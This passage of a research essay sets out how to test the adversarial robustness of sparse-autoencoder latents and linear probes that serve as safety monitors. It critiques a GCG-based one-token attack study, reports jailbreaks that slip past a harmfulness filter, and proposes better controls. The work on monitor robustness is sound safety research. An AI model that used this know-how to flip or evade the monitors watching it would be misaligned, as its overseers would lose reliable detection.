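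| 5% | 1.65 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.20 |

The rarest readout looks almost five times as robust as the most common one when measured on all texts, but more than three times as fragile when measured only where it is on. The tester should therefore match the firing rate and report switching on separately from switching off. A random sample of latents won't automatically match the firing rate. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data with known true features, most types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features when frequencies varied, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

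Comparison probes should be about as accurate as the target, because an inaccurate probe tends to have many texts close to its threshold. A probe trained on fully shuffled labels can't match the accuracy of an accurate target, so the tester should also include accurate probes for unrelated properties. For every probe, the tester should count only the texts that it classified correctly before the attack.

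The features being compared should come from the same layer, even if probes are similarly accurate on other layers. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0) because word identity was harder to read there. A comparison across layers can therefore reflect how easily a probe can read word identity rather than anything about the target.

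Whether to match the margin depends on which layer the attack perturbs. If it perturbs the layer the readout uses, matching the margin leaves nothing to compare, as it does for random directions. If it perturbs an earlier layer, matching both the margin and the length of the weights isolates the effect of the layers in between. A tester who wants to measure total robustness should leave the margin unmatched.

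The probes also need to be trained the same way. Ilyas and colleagues point out that their definition could count a robust useful feature combined with a useless fragile one as a single non-robust feature. Suppose a probe has weights of length 1 and a margin of 2, and someone adds a perpendicular component of length 3 along a direction in which real activations never vary. Once the threshold is adjusted, every classification and margin stays the same. But the weights now have length √10, so the flip distance falls from 2 to 0.63, even though the model has not changed. Regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, tends to remove such components, so a regularized target would have an unfair advantage over unregularized comparison features.

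### Ranking the target in an invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a tester measures the flip distance of a target, 200 random readouts and a language feature on one activation with 4,096 dimensions. All are linear readouts with weights of length 1 and similar firing rates. The target flips at 3.0 and the language feature at 7.5. The random readouts flip at distances between 1.6 and 4.8, with a median of 2.9, and 92 of them flip at 3.0 or more.

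The target ranks 93rd of 201 when the tester includes it with the random readouts. Under the hypothesis that it is just another random readout, the probability of ranking at least this high is

p = (1 + 92) / (1 + 200) = 0.46

The ones in the formula count the target itself, because under the hypothesis it is one more draw from the same distribution. They also keep the p-value above zero. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) applies the same rule to a classifier that identifies imagined digits from brain recordings. None of 100,000 random reorderings of the labels matched its accuracy, so the p-value was 1/100,001. For the language feature in the invented example, no random readout reaches 7.5, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

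The target's result gives no reason to think the target is more robust than a random readout. This doesn't prove that the two are equally robust, so the tester should also report that the target's flip distance is 3 percent above the median. The language feature's distance is 2.6 times the median, which shows the test can detect robustness.

Other tests of the same features would hide this difference:

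| Test | Target | Random readouts | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random pushes of length 20 | No flips | No flips | No flips |
| Optimized push of length 3 | Flips | 108 of 200 flip | Does not flip |
| Optimized push of length 5 | Flips | All flip | Does not flip |
| Optimized push of length 10 | Flips | All flip | Flips |

The random pushes don't separate any of the features. Even the most fragile readout, with a flip distance of 1.6, would flip less than once in a million draws. The push of length 10 doesn't separate them either, because it exceeds every flip distance. A tester who ran only these two tests would conclude that all the features survive noise and fail under attack, and would miss the robustness of the language feature.

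The number of comparison features limits how small the p-value can be. With 19, the smallest possible value is 0.05. A tester who examines 20 targets and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 20 needs at least 399 comparison features for any target to pass. Dividing the threshold this way guards against the mistake in the salmon study.

The target needs a separate ranking against each kind of comparison feature. It might be more robust than all 200 random directions but only half of a set of equally accurate probes, in which case its robustness would be ordinary for a feature even though it is unusual for a direction. Pooling the groups would give a p-value that depends mostly on how many of each the tester included.

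### Relative and absolute robustness

Comparisons with random readouts can support a claim that a feature is special, but a claim that a monitor is safe to rely on needs support from the absolute flip distance. If an attacker can push the activation by 3.5, the target in the example flips, however many random readouts flip too.

A feature can be safe against a particular attacker without being more robust than a random readout, and it can be more robust than random readouts without being safe. The target is no more robust than a random readout, but it is safe against an attacker limited to pushes of length 1. The language feature is more robust than every random readout, but it is unsafe against an attacker who can push by 10. A developer who wants to deploy a monitor should start with what the attacker can do, for example by measuring how far permitted text edits move the activations. Someone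 who claims that a model represents harm in an unusually stable way needs the comparison with random readouts.

A weak search can leave the relative result correct but make a safety claim wrong. Suppose an optimizer returns distances 50 percent too long for every feature. The rankings stay the same, but the target's measured flip distance is 3.0 when its true distance is 2.0. An attacker with a limit of 2.5 can flip a monitor that appeared to be out of reach. A safety claim therefore needs a lower bound on the flip distance. Comparison features can't provide this bound, so it has to come from an exact calculation or a certificate.

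A large flip distance is also not enough if the feature measures the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues tested their harmfulness score on 100 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts, 27 of which succeeded against Llama. The score separated harmful requests from harmless ones well, but it tended to be lower for the successful attacks than for the failed ones. A filter that wrongly blocked about 6 percent of harmless prompts stopped 42.5 percent of the failed attacks but only 14.8 percent of the successful ones. Luo and colleagues attribute about half of the successful attacks that got through to requests the filter would have missed even without the jailbreak prompt, so the attacker did not need to flip the readout in those cases.

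## A published test examined: sparse autoencoder latents under one-token changes

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li and colleagues perturbed SAE latents with both synonyms and optimized tokens, and concluded that the latents are fragile. The peer-reviewed version appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The attack clearly works, but the study lacks the controls needed to tell whether SAE latents are more fragile than other readouts. Its most striking contrast also probably compares different sets of latents.

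### How the test works

The study tests five SAEs across Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Each trial starts with two unrelated short texts, x₁ and x₂. In the AdvBench dataset, x₁ is a harmful request and x₂ is a harmless one. The other three datasets pair business headlines with sports headlines, positive film reviews with negative ones, and sentences about the arts with sentences about science. For every combination of dataset, model and SAE, the team chose 200 pairs that shared less than 30 percent of their active latents, or less than 35 percent for Gemma 2 2B.

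The team added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the latents at the end of that phrase. The attack can replace one token of the original text or add one after it. It adapts greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method first used to find text that makes models produce harmful output. In each round, the attack uses the gradient to shortlist 300 tokens for one position, tests a random sample of them in the model, and keeps the best token found so far. The team ran a separate search at every position and averaged the results. A real attacker would use the most vulnerable position, so in this respect the averages understate the threat.

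An untargeted attack tries to move the latents as far as possible from those of x₁, while a targeted attack tries to make them resemble those of x₂. Either attack can aim at all the active latents together or at a single latent. The measure for all the latents together is

overlap = (number of latents in the top k for both texts) / k

where k is the number of latents active on x₂. For single latents, the measure is the share of attacks that switch the chosen latent on or off.

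For the average-case test, a language model wrote 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym, and the team averaged the results:

| Measure | Synonym | Optimized token |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original's latents | 66 to 73% | Roughly 20 to 30% |
| Selected latents flipped | 0% | Over 60% |
| Selected latents flipped, switching off only | 0% | About 90% |

In one example, replacing "to" with "mycelium" in the headline "Colgate to cut workforce" moved a latent from 4th to 1,247th among all latents. In another, adding "MyBatis", the name of a Java library, to the end of a harmful request reduced the overlap with the original from 100 to 20 percent. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text.

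### The gap depends on the measure

Synonym substitutions remove about 30 percent of the original set of active latents, so the latents are already unstable when measured by overlap. Synonyms had no effect in the test of single latents. Both results can be true because overlap counts every active latent, including those barely above their thresholds, while the synonym test of single latents used only the five strongest or five weakest latents on each text.

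Later work supports this explanation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained SAEs that keep the k largest values and checked which active latents switched off when the text was paraphrased. In GPT-2, 94.1 percent of the latents closest to the cutoff switched off, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest from it. Swapping in synonyms in Li and colleagues' test could therefore change which weak latents are active, in many cases, without affecting the strongest ones.

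Overlap can also fall when no latent switches off. Suppose a text has 100 active latents and k is 100. Adding a token leaves all 100 on and activates 80 more, each stronger than most of the original ones. The new top 100 contains only 20 of the original latents, so the overlap is 20 percent. This can happen with the Gemma SAEs because the number of active latents varies from text to text. The Llama SAE keeps a fixed number active, so old latents switch off when new ones switch on.

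*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of originally active latents that are off after the change. It applies this measure to phrases that grow by one adjective at a time, on the reasoning that a yellow shovel is still a shovel and should keep the shovel latents. The active latents changed much more than human judgements of the meaning did. If ordinary adjectives can change the latents this much, a large drop in overlap after a one-token edit is weak evidence of an adversarial weakness.

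### The 0 and 90 percent probably describe different latents

The contrast between 0 percent for synonyms and about 90 percent for the attack looks like the clearest result in the study. But the team ran the synonym test only in its untargeted form, and the 90 percent figure appears to come from targeted attacks. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, the first version of the study, gave the two kinds of attack separately. These are the ranges across two models, two datasets, and both added and replaced tokens:

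| Attack | Latents selected | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Weakest or strongest on x₁ | 0% | 23 to 34% |
| Targeted | On for one text and off for the other | 56 to 64% | 82 to 95% |

The fair comparison for switching latents off is therefore probably between 0 percent and about 23 to 34 percent. This is an inference, because the first version selected ten latents per text instead of five and used fewer datasets. The gap remains, but it is about a third as large as it first appears.

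Random changes and the optimizer both failed every time to switch latents on. Li and colleagues attribute the optimizer's failures to dead latents, which never activate on any text. That is the most likely explanation, since they chose the latents with the lowest values. Neither result is evidence of robustness. A tester could confirm the explanation by checking whether these latents ever activate on a large collection of texts.

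The strongest latents on x₁ raise the opposite problem, because some may respond to the phrase added to the end of every text and stay on whatever comes before it. Targeted attacks exclude such latents by selecting only latents that are off on x₂, which would explain why switching off succeeds much more often in those attacks. Nobody has reported how often synonyms switch off the latents selected for targeted attacks.

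### How much of the gap comes from searching?

The attack result is the best one found, while the synonym figure is an average. The published settings imply 1,000 candidates per position for a single latent, and 2,000 or 6,000 for the whole set, depending on the goal. Many candidates are repeats because they are drawn from a shortlist of 300 tokens. If the shortlist never changed during a search, 1,000 random picks would cover about 290 different tokens.

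For single latents, this mismatch matters less than it seems. If the synonym test used 200 texts, 50 rewordings and five latents, it produced 50,000 readings, and fewer than 25 of them were flips if the rate rounds to 0.0 percent. Choosing the most damaging of the 50 synonyms for each latent on each text would then flip less than 2.5 percent of the 1,000 pairs of text and latent.

The mismatch could explain a large part of the gap in overlap. The study does not report the standard deviation of overlap after a synonym replacement, but suppose it is 10 points, with a mean of 70 percent. The lowest of 50 values would then average about 48 percent, and the lowest of 300 about 41 percent. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the lowest of 300 would average around 24 percent, as low as the attack's result.

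In the first version of the study, the team tested tokens optimized against one model on the other, which is a rough substitute for the missing control. Such a token functions mainly as a strange word in an ordinary sentence when given to the second model, although it may also exploit a weakness that the two models share.

| Replacement token | Overlap with the original's latents |
|---|---|
| Synonym, average of 50 | 66 to 73% |
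| Optimized against the other model | 56 to 59% |
| Optimized against the same model | 15 to 20% |

The synonym figures come from the later version, so the rows are only roughly comparable. They suggest that a strange token does somewhat more damage than a synonym, and that optimizing against the right model adds about 40 points. So selection among ordinary replacements probably isn't the whole explanation, but a test with random tokens would give much stronger evidence.

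Testing random tokens would also help explain an odd result in the first version. At layer 20 of Llama, unrelated texts shared 32 percent of their latents on average, but after the attack added a single token, a text shared only 11 percent with its original. The same pattern held at every layer the team tested in both models. One possible reason is that many of the successful tokens are programming terms, such as "UITableView" and "setImageBitmap", which may switch off latents that ordinary English sentences share. If so, part of the change is a correct response to text that now contains code.

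### The probes were never under attack

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to separate the SAE's weaknesses from the model's. The probes detected with at least 90 percent accuracy whether a text was harmful, positive, about business, or about the arts. On 600 attacked texts per probe, the share of missed detections rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest rise, for sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, equals 27 extra misses. The team concluded that the attacks do not substantially alter the model's internal representations.

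The probes had an easier test than the latents because the optimizer chose every token for its effect on the latents. The result shows that attacks on latents rarely transfer to these probes, not that the probes resist attacks aimed at them. Transfer was poor even between SAEs. In the first version, untargeted attacks on all the latents lost about half their effect when the team moved them to the other model. Linear probes could be as easy to flip as latents if someone optimized a token against them.

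The probes also detect broader properties than most latents do. Harmfulness and the language of a text usually show in several words, so changing one token should not remove them. A latent may respond to something much narrower, such as a particular kind of verb.

A probe can stay accurate even when the activations change a lot, if the change is mostly at right angles to the probe's direction. The SAE computes its latents directly from the activations, so the latents can change only if the activations do. The study doesn't report the size of that change, so it may have been large. A more direct test would compare it with the distance between the activations for two unrelated texts and with the change caused by swapping in synonyms.

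The first version used a test that gives better evidence that the model's behaviour survived. It had the model complete the sentence "The previous sentence is about" and used a second language model to judge whether the topic was still the same. The topic stayed the same after 93 to 100 percent of successful attacks, and the second model's judgments matched human labels on 98 of 100 examples. But topic is a broad measure, so a latent for a company's name could correctly switch off when an edit removes the name, even though the text is still about business.

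### What the fragility claim still needs

The study shows that someone with full access to these models can usually find a one-token change that replaces most of the strongest latents, and can often switch off a chosen latent. This matters to a developer who relies on one latent at one position to catch an adversary. In one attack on a well-labelled latent, the sentence described a man who "hurled" a radio. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence switched off a latent for verbs such as "hurled" and "fled", although "hurled" was still there.

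The latent in that example was active at three words in the sentence, and the team used a different edit to switch it off at each one. A monitor that takes a latent's highest value anywhere in the text might be harder to fool, because the attacker would need a single edit that switches the latent off everywhere. The study didn't test this kind of monitor.

Evaluating the broader claim, that SAE representations are fragile and may be unsuitable for monitoring, requires comparing them with alternatives such as probes. If probes fail just as often under the same attack, replacing the SAE with probes would not help. Li and colleagues say their results are not a verdict against SAEs, and suggest using the attacks to filter out unreliable latents.

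### Later studies

Follow-up studies have examined ordinary rewording, training and the model's behaviour, but none of those described here repeats the attack with the missing controls. The paraphrase study is the most useful because it shows which latents are likely to be fragile. In their widest SAE for GPT-2, Huang and colleagues found that latents active between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time survived a paraphrase in 58.5 percent of cases, compared with 95.6 percent for latents active at least half the time.

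The survival rate of rare latents depended more on how many latents the SAE keeps active than on the size of its dictionary. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 reduced the rate from 64.5 to 49.7 percent, although it also made the SAE's reconstructions more accurate. Varying the dictionary size changed the rate by only about 2 points. A comparison of two SAEs can therefore be misleading if one keeps more latents active. Huang and colleagues also added a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors after a paraphrase, which raised the survival rate of rare latents by 8.8 points. They did not test whether this objective helps against perturbations chosen by an optimizer.

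Rare latents are also less reproducible. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting points. The latents that did not reappear were mostly rare ones that respond to surface forms, such as particular words, and individually had little effect on the model's predictions. Even without running an attack, a tester therefore has reason to expect such latents to be fragile.

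Another follow-up measured the robustness of a model's answers rather than its latents. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced a model's activations at one layer with their SAE reconstructions and then tried to make the model produce harmful answers. Across six models, the median success rate of GCG attacks fell from 55 to 19 percent. The success rate of an attack that doesn't use gradients also fell, from 19 to 10 percent, so hidden gradients are unlikely to be the full explanation. These results don't necessarily contradict the original study, because an SAE could make a model harder to jailbreak and still have latents that are easy to switch off.

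### A better version of the experiment

The new experiment should keep the texts, models and SAEs, but test every perturbation on the same latents. As in the targeted attacks, these latents should be on for x₁ and off for x₂, which excludes dead latents and those that respond to the added phrase. The tester should report both the overlap and the share of original latents that switch off.

Matching the search effort is harder for synonyms than for other tokens, because few words have 300 synonyms. The tester could limit the optimizer to the same 50 rewordings that the average-case test uses and have it select the most damaging one. The full attack needs a separate control, in which the tester tries equally many random tokens at the same position and keeps the most damaging one. Reporting the average for the random tokens too would show how much damage a strange token does without selection.

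The tester should then aim the same attack at the linear probes, with the same shortlist, number of rounds and positions. This would take fairly little compute, since the original experiment attacked five latents per text and each dataset has only one probe. The tester should also train and attack narrower probes that detect the properties described by the latents' labels. Otherwise, a difference between latents and probes could reflect how specific the properties are.

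Comparison latents should match the targets in firing rate and in flip distance at the SAE's layer, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the earlier layers. Some could come from the partly random SAEs described earlier, and others could be latents that don't reappear across training runs.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The attack flips narrow probes as often as latents | The weakness is not specific to SAEs |
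| The attack flips latents much more often than narrow probes | SAE latents are more fragile than probes |
| The best random token does as much damage as the optimized one | Trying many tokens is enough, without gradients |
| The attack flips latents from partly random SAEs equally often | Fully training the SAE adds no robustness |

With 200 texts, a flip rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Testing five latents per text reduces the error, but by less than 1,000 independent trials would, because one strange token can affect all five latents. If the tester used separate texts for latents and probes, the difference between their flip rates would have a standard error of about 5 points, so only gaps of 10 points or more would be convincing. Using the same texts for both usually makes smaller differences detectable.
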